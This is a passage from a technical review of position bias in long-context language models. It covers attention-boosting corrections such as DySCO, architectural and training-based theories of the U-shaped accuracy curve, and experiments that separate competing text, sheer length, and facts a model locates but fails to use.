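When Li and colleagues boosted roughly passages 5 to 25, the U-shaped accuracy curve turned upside down, with the highest accuracy in the middle. With a suitable number of heads (41 to 48 in the 8-billion-parameter model), the curve became roughly flat, with little loss of accuracy at the ends. Boosting all 30 passages equally did not improve accuracy in the middle in this way and sometimes lowered it slightly.

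This is stronger evidence than sorting provides, because the order never changed and about 20 distractors got the same boost as the answer passage, so the boost didn't reveal which passage held the answer. However, *P* amplifies features associated with relevance, so SEKA may also have made the answer passage easier to tell apart from the boosted distractors. The extra attention could also correct errors without reversing their cause, by compensating for a weakness in how later layers use text from the middle.

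The method used to change attention also matters. PASTA, an older method that rescales the weights after the softmax, generally reduced the models' accuracy, whether it boosted attention to the middle of the context or to all of it. If Li and colleagues had tried only PASTA, they might have concluded that attention wasn't the problem.

### DySCO: boosting attention at every step

All these corrections set the attention or the order of the text before the answer begins. But a model that reasons in several steps needs different text at each step. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving a model a list of connections between points and asking it to trace a path of four connections. Each point on the path has only one onward connection, so every step is a simple lookup.

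Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% on short inputs to about 20% at 32,000 tokens. Its retrieval heads, which attend to the needed text, still ranked the right connection in the top 5% at most steps, but the share of attention they gave it fell sharply.

DySCO uses this ranking to change the attention before the model writes each token:

1. Run the model up to its middle layers and average the attention of the retrieval heads, together with a fading average from earlier steps.
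2. Select the highest-ranked tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
3. Run the whole model with log β added to the selected tokens' scores in every head, where β is 2 or 2.5.

If the selected tokens together have weight *A* in a head, the weight α of each one becomes

$$\alpha' = \frac{\beta\alpha}{1 + (\beta - 1)A}.$$

With β = 2, a weight of 0.01 rises to 0.019 in a head where *A* is 0.05, but only to 0.0105 where *A* is 0.9. The boost therefore mostly affects heads that gave the selected text little attention.

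Ye and colleagues also tested whether the choice of tokens mattered by selecting them with random heads, and by selecting them with the retrieval heads once at the start instead of at every step. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent on the path task and on two sets of questions about long texts.

| Tokens that get the boost | Path task, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 | ∞Bench multiple choice, 128,000 |
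|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| Chosen by random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Chosen once by retrieval heads | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |
| Chosen at every step by retrieval heads | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |

On the path task, nearly all of the gain depends on boosting the right tokens at the right time, so the gain is good evidence that attention to the needed text was too weak. On LongBench v2, random heads produced almost half of the gain, so a large part of it doesn't depend on which text the retrieval heads favour.

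Sharpening all attention equally also helped in some cases. On the path task at 16,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19% to 25%. This makes it more plausible that sharpening accounts for some of the gains from the dummy correction, although the models and tasks differ. At 32,000 tokens, sharpening lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 21% to 19%, while DySCO raised it to 33%.

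DySCO corrects for weak attention wherever the needed text appears, so its gains are not evidence about position bias. It also boosts attention to far more than the answer passage, including the model's own notes, and makes generation about 1.7 times slower.

On 32,000-token inputs, Qwen3-8B completed only 2% of the paths with DySCO and 1% without it. Each input lists about 2,000 connections, so one that ranks in the top 5% may still have nearly 100 others above it. A selection of 4,096 tokens holds about 250 connections, and the right one gets the same boost as the others.

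## Where position bias comes from: architecture and training

Measured attention profiles show that models favour some positions, but not why. Some explanations attribute the bias to the transformer's design, mainly the causal mask and the residual connections, which would produce it even before training. Others attribute it to training, where the needed information may appear in some positions more often than in others.

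### Four tokens and two layers

Four tokens are enough to show the simplest architectural explanation. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens, and the heads pass vectors on unchanged. After layer 1, the first vector still contains only token 1. The second is half token 1 and half token 2, the third is an equal mix of the first three tokens, and the fourth is an equal mix of all four.

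In layer 2, the last token again averages all four vectors, which are now mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the result is

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.52.$$

Token 2 is missing from the first vector, so its share is ¼(½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.27. Token 3 gets ¼(⅓ + ¼) = 0.15, and token 4 gets ¼ × ¼ = 0.06.

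The last token gives every token a weight of 0.25 in both layers, yet it depends about eight times as much on token 1 as on itself. Token 1's extra influence comes through tokens 2 and 3, so a chart of the last token's attention would show no position bias. A position effect on accuracy could therefore arise without any head attending to the wrong text, which would make claim 2 true and claim 3 false.

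If we add a residual connection so that each layer's output is half the old vector and half the attention average, then after two layers a quarter of the result has skipped attention in both layers, half has gone through it once, and a quarter twice.

| Part of the result | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped attention twice (¼) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Averaged once (½) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
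| Averaged twice (¼) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Total influence is U-shaped across token positions. Early tokens have more influence because the causal mask gives them more routes to the final position, and the last token has more because the residual connection preserves its own vector.

The U-shaped curve depends on the balance between the two. The same calculation for 24 layers gives very different results depending on whether the layers keep half of their input or 95% of it.

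| Layers | Kept by each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 24 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 24 | 95% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

### The causal mask in deep networks

Real models don't attend uniformly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the bias towards the start also occurs with learned attention. (This MIT group is not the one that studied retrieval heads.) The proof covers networks with a causal mask and one head per layer, but no residual connections or feedforward layers. It also assumes that the learned matrices stay within fixed limits at every depth.

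Under these assumptions, attention scores can't become arbitrarily large or small, so the softmax gives every visible token at least some minimum weight ε. The first token can attend only to itself, so any influence that reaches it stays there, and every layer sends it at least a fraction ε of the rest. After *t* layers, the share of token *j* is at most

$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t,$$

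where *C* is a constant below 1. As the number of layers grows, the last token comes to depend on the first token alone.

A model can be far from this limit. If the smallest weight in a 40-layer model is one billionth, the factor that multiplies *C* is still about 0.999 for a token on page 40 of the lease. The theorem establishes the direction of the drift, but not that the drift is large in a real model.

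Wu and colleagues then added positional encodings. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score equal to the distance between the two tokens times a constant *m*. In a single layer, this makes attention fade with distance. Over *t* layers, the number of routes between the tokens grows with distance, and the total influence at distance *x* is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}, \qquad \text{with its peak near } x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}.$$

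With 40 layers and *m* = 0.01, the peak is about 4,000 tokens back. More layers move it towards the start of the text, and a larger penalty moves it towards the end. But influence falls on both sides of the peak, so this theory alone doesn't predict a U-shaped curve. For RoPE, Wu and colleagues derive a similar but weaker decay, assuming that the model uses the slowly rotating pairs and that queries and keys point in nearly the same direction.

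They also trained small attention-only networks on lists of eight items, each followed by a label. The network had to give the label of the listed item that matched a query. Although the matching item was equally likely to be at any position in the training lists, the trained networks were more accurate when it came early. This bias was stronger in networks with more layers, and ALiBi and RoPE reduced it. This is evidence that architecture can affect accuracy as well as influence, at least in very small models.

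### Untrained networks

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) extended the four-token calculation to texts of any length. Uniform attention is a realistic assumption for an untrained network, because random queries and keys give scores close to zero. RoPE doesn't change this, since rotating a random vector gives an equally random vector.

Let *x* be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, *H* the number of layers, and α the share of each layer's output that comes from attention. For long texts, the influence at *x* on the last token is

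$$\rho(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!},$$

where a value of 1 is an equal share. Each term covers the routes that go through attention *r* times. The last token gets an additional $(1-\alpha)^H$ for the route that skips attention in every layer.

Without residual connections (α = 1), only the last term remains, and it has (*H* − 1)! in the denominator. In a 24-layer network, influence halfway through the text would then be about 8 × 10⁻²⁷. Chowdhury calls the middle a factorial "dead zone", but also notes that routes that skip some layers raise the influence there. By the same formula, the influence halfway through is about 0.0001 when α is 0.5, and 0.55 when α is 0.05.

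Chowdhury tested the theory on a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens, using gradients to measure how much the output depended on each position. The measured profile was U-shaped and had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one. Removing RoPE hardly changed the profile's shape. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest, far below the factorial figure for networks without residual connections. Untrained GPT-2 models also had a U-shaped profile.

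In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, the ratio rose to about 1,000, averaged over 200 texts. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the bias. However, a good model should depend heavily on the last few words, because they usually help most in predicting the next one. A higher peak at the end raises the ratio even if the model uses the middle as well as it should. Training also produced sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents, so it changed the profile's shape as well as its depth.

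Chowdhury adds that training is slower for the middle because the signal that adjusts the weights is weaker there. Over 100 training steps, the valley in the middle deepened relative to the peak at the end of the context. But 100 steps is a tiny fraction of normal training. Chowdhury also does not account for all positions sharing the same learned matrices, so a head that learns to match a question with a clause a few hundred tokens back can apply this at other positions. Each token in the middle of a training text is also the most recent one when the model predicts the token after it.

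The paper also presents its result as the true origin of attention sinks. But with uniform attention no token gets an unusually large weight, so the calculation explains why influence is concentrated but not why attention weights are. The causal mask also can't be the whole cause of sinks, since Gu and colleagues' sink-free models also generated text from left to right.

### How much each layer keeps

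Herasimchyk and colleagues, who improved attention rollout by estimating each layer's residual share, used the improved version to explain where position bias comes from. In their theory, layer *t* takes a share $\lambda_t$ from attention and keeps the rest:

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)}.$$

The matrix $A^{(t)}$ describes how attention moves information between positions, and multiplying the matrices for all layers gives the influence of each position. The theory assumes that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later positions than earlier tokens do. Under this assumption, Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that each additional layer moves influence towards the start, while a stronger residual connection or a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens moves it towards the end.

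They also explained why real models don't come to depend on the first token alone, which Wu and colleagues had left open. Under assumptions like those of the MIT proof, the outcome depends on the sum of the $\lambda_t$. If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, all influence ends up on the first token. If it stays finite, later tokens keep some. The four-token example follows this pattern. Over 24 layers, λ = 0.5 gives a sum of 12 and leaves almost no influence for the last token, while λ = 0.05 gives a sum of 1.2 and produces a U-shaped pattern of influence.

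Herasimchyk and colleagues compared predicted profiles of influence with those measured in ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three collections of text and inputs of 256 tokens. They calculated how far, as a fraction of the text's length, influence would have to move on average to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. This distance averaged 0.62 for a theory without residual connections and 0.09 for theirs. Their theory was still the closest for every model at 2,048 tokens, and it was also the closest when they measured influence with a form of ablation that sets one token's vector to zero at a time.

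As a harder test of the theory, the researchers multiplied the output of every attention step in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual connection unchanged. The theory correctly predicted whether influence would rise or fall at the start and at the end in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted.

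This is the strongest evidence on real models that the mask and residual connections shape influence, but it doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The values of $\lambda_t$ come from trained models. In models with RoPE, $A^{(t)}$ does too, because removing the content from the queries and keys would also remove the rotations. Chowdhury raises this objection to an earlier version of the theory, and it is the reason for testing random weights.

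A U-shaped curve is also not inevitable. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that meets all their assumptions, in which the last token gives 98% of its attention to the middle one. With a total mixing of 2, the three positions have influences of 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14.

### Two models in continuous depth

Two other papers replace the stack of layers with a continuous process. *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) represents tokens as points on a circle that move under the influence of earlier points. It proves that, if the process is short enough, the chance of recovering a token from the last one is a U-shaped function of the token's position, with a single lowest point. In this model, tokens near the end have an advantage because of an ALiBi-style preference for nearby tokens, whereas in Chowdhury's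 theory the advantage comes from the residual connection. The effect of position shrinks in proportion to the number of tokens. The theory does not cover RoPE, and the model has no trained weights.

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, traced the output's sensitivity backwards through the layers and followed how it changed during training. They found conditions which guarantee that positions at both ends influence the output more than those in the middle, but concluded that neither the causal mask nor the residual connection alone forces this pattern. Their experiments were small simulations, which according to Herasimchyk and colleagues used 48 positions and four numbers per position.

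### Position bias learned in training

Training data can produce a U-shaped accuracy curve when the relevant item is sometimes first and sometimes last. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the same lists of eight items, but put the matching item either first or last in each list. With RoPE or the original sinusoidal encoding, the networks were most accurate at the two ends and least accurate in the middle. The U shape did not appear when the match was equally likely at every position, or when it was always first, always in the middle or always last. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the networks learned to favour the start but not the end.

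MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), an article for the general public, says that the researchers discovered the mechanism behind the neglect of the middle. It also mentions training data as a cause, and the experiments suggest that it is an important one, since only one kind of training data produced the U-shaped pattern. We don't know whether ordinary text is skewed in the same way. Wu and colleagues note that people often put important information at the beginning or end, but they didn't measure how often.

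The training task can matter as well as the data. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025), trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words, so words near the end mattered more.

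- **Free recall:** The models repeated nearly all the words correctly but tended to begin with the start of the list.
- **Running span:** The models did best on the words closest to the end.
- **Both together:** Two sizes of GPT-2 recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. A model with the larger Llama-3.2-1B design still recalled almost everything, but tended to begin its answer with words from either end.

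The preference for the end follows from what running span requires. The preference for the start is less obvious, because free recall treats all positions alike. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other designs on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right, also favoured the start, but T5, a transformer that reads its input in both directions, did not. This result fits the theories about the causal mask, although the designs differ in more than reading direction.

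They also disrupted the attention layers in which the first token received most of the attention. Free recall got worse, running span hardly changed, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks no longer showed a U-shaped accuracy curve. Accuracy fell across the whole list, though, so disrupting these attention sinks flattened the curve without improving recall of the middle.

These are small models and artificial lists, but a large model also provides evidence that training can reduce the bias. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long texts. In needle tests with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the right answer was initially least probable when the needle was 30% to 80% of the way through the input. As training continued, the right answer became more probable on inputs longer than 40,000 tokens, and the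 middle's disadvantage shrank substantially.

### From architecture to accuracy

Recent models show only small gaps over 20 documents, even though they still have the causal masks and residual connections that create the bias before training. One reason is that a trained head can give a relevant token far more than an equal share of its attention. Suppose that in layer 2 of the four-token example with residual connections, the last token gives 0.9 of its attention to token 2 and divides the rest equally. The influences of the four tokens change from 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39 to 0.20, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.32. Token 2, in the middle, now has the most influence, although the mask and the residual connection are unchanged.

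The influence profiles also average over many ordinary texts, in which most tokens have little to do with the next word. A model with a low average for the middle may still use a notice clause there when the user asks about it, and a weaker influence may not change which answer is most probable. Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. say that their work doesn't establish a link with retrieval accuracy.

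Training alone can change a model's accuracy curve, which is the clearest evidence that architecture doesn't determine accuracy. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, its 20-document curve became nearly flat, although the model kept its causal mask and residual connections. The bias returned with 30 documents, but it favoured the end over the start. If the architecture's original profile had re-emerged, the start should have had an advantage too.

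A purely architectural explanation also has trouble explaining the effect of length. In Chowdhury's formula, influence depends on relative position, so the middle of 20 short documents should be at the same disadvantage as the middle of an 80-page lease. In practice, a model's performance can be nearly the same wherever the relevant text appears in a short input, but vary with position in a longer one. This difference is easier to explain by training, which usually includes many more short texts than long ones.

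Larger models usually have more layers, which in the MIT theory means a stronger pull towards the start. But in the English 20-document test, the larger Qwen3 models had smaller gaps than the smallest one. Larger models may have learned to take a smaller share from attention in each layer, or simply to find relevant text more reliably.

Architecture still matters, since Wu and colleagues' networks favoured the start even after training on unbiased lists. Most plausibly, it gives models an initial preference, which training can then strengthen, weaken or reverse at the lengths and on the tasks it covers. None of the papers on large models tested this by measuring both influence and accuracy at each position. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one model on long documents, with the answers spread evenly for one copy and concentrated at the beginning and end for the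 other. If only the second copy developed a U-shaped accuracy curve, the training data would be responsible. If both did, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

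## Competing text, sheer length, and facts found but not used

Suppose a model gives the tenant the wrong date even though the lease contains the notice clause. Besides the clause's position, researchers have proposed three explanations for such errors, each of which predicts different results. Competing text, such as a superseded draft, may draw attention away from the clause. Length alone may cause errors, whatever the added text contains. Or the model may find the clause but fail to use it.

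| | Competing text draws attention away | Length itself does harm | Fact found but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding neutral filler | Little effect | Accuracy falls | No clear prediction |
| Replacing neutral filler with rivals, same length | Accuracy falls | No effect | Accuracy may fall |
| Attention on the clause in wrong answers | Low | No clear prediction | Normal |
| Forcing more attention to the clause | Corrects the answer | No clear prediction | Doesn't help |

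Only the explanation in the first column is a version of claim 3, that errors happen because attention goes to the wrong text. Several of the explanations can be true of the same model, or even the same error.

### Attention dilution

Attention dilution is the loss of attention on one token as other tokens enter the softmax. Suppose the answer token has a score of 10 and 10,000 other tokens each have a score of 0. The exponential of 10 is about 22,026, so the answer token's weight is 22,026 / 32,026 = 0.69. Adding two competing tokens that each have a score of 10 lowers the weight to 22,026 / 76,079 = 0.29.

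Neutral text can have the same effect, but only in much larger amounts. Each rival takes as much attention as 22,000 neutral tokens, so the weight would also drop to 0.29 if the neutral text grew from 10,000 to 54,000 tokens, about the length of the lease. Dilution is therefore consistent with harm from both competition and length. The weight depends on how far the answer token's score is above the others.

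Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, calculated the lead that guarantees a given weight. Among *T* tokens, the answer token gets a weight of at least 1 − ε if its score exceeds every other score by

$$\log\frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a weight of 0.9, the lead must be 13.1 among 53,000 tokens and 16.0 among a million. The required lead grows slowly, but nothing makes a trained head's scores grow with it. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* adds that the highest competing score tends to rise with the number of candidates, so a long text is more likely to contain a high-scoring competitor by chance.

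Bansal and colleagues also tried to increase the lead. They ran a few training steps on the input itself, changing only the matrices that produce queries. This raised Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-text benchmarks. Because the keys and values of the input stayed fixed, the gain had to come from changes in the attention weights. The benchmarks don't mark the answer passage, so these results don't show whether it received more attention.

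*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the answer passage's lead over competing text in Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads. The answer passage's average score was 7 to 10 points above that of a repeated filler sentence ("The grass is green" and so on), but only 2 to 3 points above that of hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the same topic without the answer. On average, one hard-distractor token received as much attention as 340 filler tokens. If hard distractors make up a tenth of the added text, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to that text.

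This predicts that the first few distractors cause most of the loss of accuracy, and they usually did. Gao and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the filler in 128,000-token inputs with hard distractors. On one set of questions, replacing the first tenth caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss of accuracy.

### Correct recitation, wrong answers

The best-known evidence that competing text isn't the whole explanation comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the information needed and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The information came first, where models usually find it easily. The problems were exam questions (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), programming tasks (HumanEval) and sums of three variables from a list of 50.

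Du and colleagues checked whether the models could find the text by asking them, in a separate run, to recite the needed text and the question word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited both without error for 970 of 1,000 exam questions at 30,000 tokens. Yet its accuracy on those questions was 24.2% lower than without filler.

Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction by replacing the essays with spaces, which generally reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. Next, they hid the filler with an attention mask while still counting its positions, so the models could attend only to the problem, as in the short version. The table shows accuracy in percent.

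| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

No competing text can explain these losses, because the models couldn't attend to any. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm.

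Perfect recitation shows that the model can find a passage when told to copy it, but the model may attend to something else when it solves the problem. Du and colleagues did not measure attention in either run, so the recitation test does not show that the model had found the passage before it answered wrongly.

One of their examples does show a model finding a fact and then not using it. After 25,000 spaces, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't solve the problem.

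The three commercial models they tested mostly lost less. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points with spaces as filler, and none on the sums. Claude's score on exam questions fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no valid choice. Claude's published results are also identical for the sums and the programming tasks, probably because of a copying error.

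As a remedy, Du and colleagues suggest having the model recite the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recitation. On school maths problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method is useful when the model can recite reliably, but it removes both the length and the competing text, so its success doesn't show which of them had lowered accuracy.

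### Neutral filler and rival statements

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu held length fixed and varied the content. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth and ended by asking for that code. The rest was one of three things:

1. Neutral filler, which was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
2. Competing statements in the same format, each about one of 51 nouns. Some of them gave another code for the river.
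3. Neutral filler hidden by a mask, with its positions still counted, as in Du and colleagues' experiment.

Neutral filler barely reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right 96% to 100% of the time on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements instead, its accuracy was between 11% and 21%. At 32,000 tokens, random numbers lowered the right answer's log-probability by a median of 0.004 nats, compared with 4.76 nats for competing statements.

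Liu also measured how much attention the river sentence received from the eight heads that attended to it most when there was no filler. With competing statements, this attention fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. Over 126,473 trials with five models, the logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss of log-probability, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

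Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time, even though the other statements had the same format. With at least one contradiction, they were right 25% to 52% of the time.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. As Liu describes the task, nothing marks 4821 as the valid code, so no reader could know which of two codes to give. A perfect reader would assign each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss was 1.37 nats with one contradiction at 2,048 tokens, so about half of it was unavoidable. At 32,000 tokens, the average input contained about 50 contradictions, so a perfect reader would lose about 3.9 nats, most of the 4.76 that Liu measured. With a lease and a superseded draft, this loss is avoidable if the annex says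 that the draft is superseded.

The ambiguity also affects the result about attention. When several sentences answer the question equally well, a good model should divide its attention among them and give each answer a lower probability. Attention then predicts the loss because both depend on the number of contradictions. In inputs without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, but there was also little loss to explain.

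Liu names other limits. The retrieval task is synthetic, and the models that performed it have at most 3 billion parameters. Liu measured attention without changing it, whereas the corrections for position bias changed it. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more with competing statements contained at least one contradiction, so the effect of statements that only look similar is unknown at those lengths.

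### Masked filler as a test of length

Liu's third condition challenges the strongest part of Du and colleagues' evidence, because masked filler did much more harm than the same filler left visible. If masking removes all distraction and leaves only length, masked filler should do no more harm than visible filler.

| Filler | Retrieval, 32,000 tokens | Exam questions, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
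| None | – | 59.1% |
| Neutral and visible | 96–99% | 57.5% |
| Neutral and masked | 48–54% | 53.9% |
| Visible spaces | – | 36.0% |

These figures are all for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With random numbers as filler, masking the filler lowered the retrieval score by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower the score. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions, which a model never encounters in training. The size of the effect depends on the model, and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats from masking.

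Spaces can also lower scores. On the exam questions, they lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 23 points, while neutral text lowered it by less than 2. This weakens another of Du and colleagues' controls, which put the spaces before the whole problem so that the needed text stayed next to the question. Llama-3.1-8B still lost up to 20% there, but the cause may have been the thousands of consecutive spaces, which are also rare in ordinary text.

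Length may still reduce accuracy in reasoning tasks. When Liu repeated the masking experiment on exam questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, much as Du and colleagues had found. But Liu didn't test visible neutral filler on these questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, so the loss could come from length, the gap in positions, or both. The essays in Du and colleagues' first experiment were visible and did reduce accuracy at 30,000 tokens, but essays may distract a model in ways that random numbers don't. In the Context Rot Evaluation, neutral prose also had little effect on how most models did on maths problems.

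### Unrelated text without a rival answer

Text can make a correct answer less likely without suggesting another one. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the score of "Berlin" before the final softmax by 1.1, which would by itself divide the odds of "Berlin" by three. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3. Both sentences are too short for context length to explain these drops.

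Some heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence. The information they took from that sentence promoted words related to computers but did little to suppress "Berlin" directly. "Berlin" lost support because the same heads contributed less from the question's words, which is roughly the effect dilution would have.

Kukreja and colleagues, unlike Liu, changed the attention to test its effect. At the last position, they stopped about ten heads, 1% of the total, from attending to the context. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy the models had lost to irrelevant text, across four sets of maths and reading questions. Misplaced attention therefore caused a substantial part of these errors.

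Direct attention to the irrelevant text can't fully explain the drop in the right answer's score. In another test, Kukreja and colleagues blocked this attention in all the heads of the middle layers, and the score rose by at most 0.17. Giving those heads the outputs they would have produced without the irrelevant text recovered 41% to 90% of the loss. The added text has already changed the information that reaches the middle layers, so a head there can pass on the change without attending to that text. These tests added only about 12 to 100 tokens, and most of the models had about 7 billion parameters.

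### Length and competition in larger models

Other controlled comparisons support a role for competition. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) replaced the strongest competing passages with weaker ones while keeping the number and length of passages nearly constant, and models recovered some of the answers they had lost. *MUDDLE* (2026) found that gpt-5-mini scored slightly lower with distractors on the same topic than with random documents of equal length, and that the random documents left its scores close to those without distractors. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used inputs of up to a million tokens and scored finding the right document separately from answering the question. Systems with nearly perfect scores on ordinary needle tests found the right document much less often when the input also contained similar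 but wrong documents.

But Gao and colleagues also found what looks like an effect of length. In one series, they started with 131,000 tokens, of which about 26,000 were hard distractors and nearly all the rest random passages, and removed only random passages. In another, they started with mostly hard distractors and removed only those. Accuracy rose about equally in both as the context shrank to 47,000 tokens. If attention to hard distractors were the only problem, removing random passages should have helped much less. This isn't a pure test of length, because random passages may compete more strongly than a repeated sentence does. Below 47,000 tokens, removing the last hard distractors helped more than removing random passages.

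The strongest models seem to lose little to irrelevant text, at least on some tasks. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, used BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts about people's movements through the text of novels, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Arjmandi shortened each input to a quarter of its length, once by removing the middle regardless of content and once by removing only text the answer didn't depend on. The table shows accuracy in percent.

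| Model | Full input | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 6 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 16 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 28 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93 | 31 | 95 |

Removing irrelevant text raised the two weaker models' scores by 8 and 10 points. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, gained at most 2 points, well within the margin of error. The averages slightly understate the effect of filler because a quarter of the inputs had none.

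The scores in the middle column are poor because cutting out the middle almost always removed some of the needed facts. A researcher who shortened inputs that way could conclude that models need long contexts. Removing irrelevant text didn't always help either, and in a test that asked for one particular reply from a long conversation, it lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 11 points. Neither competition nor harm from length would explain that drop.

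### Models that "know but don't tell"

Researchers can test whether a model has located a fact by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, used the two tasks from the original lost-in-the-middle study, with 100 key-value pairs or 30 documents. For each layer of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they trained a linear probe to predict the position of the right pair or document from the vector of the prompt's last token, and tested it on unseen inputs.

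For the key-value pairs, the best layer's probe identified the right position almost perfectly, even when the model output a wrong value or a statement that the key was missing. For the documents, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every position. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell".

When the needed text was in the middle of the input, a probe generally could not read its location until a later layer. Lu and colleagues also compared positions in inputs of 30 to 50 documents and found that the model answered less accurately for positions where the probe's best layer came later. Finding the fact late might leave the model too few layers to use it, but something about the middle positions could also cause both the delay and the errors.

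The comparison between probe and model isn't entirely fair, because the probe only chooses one of 30 positions, while the model has to extract the answer from the document and write it down. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a fact differs from being able to cite it. A model could encode that document 14 matches the question without having moved the document's content to the last token. In the lease example, it would have located page 40 but not yet retrieved the ninety days.

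### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can read information that the model never uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read three quantities, including the nesting depth and the last open bracket. Removing the directions that encoded nesting depth had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket destroyed it.

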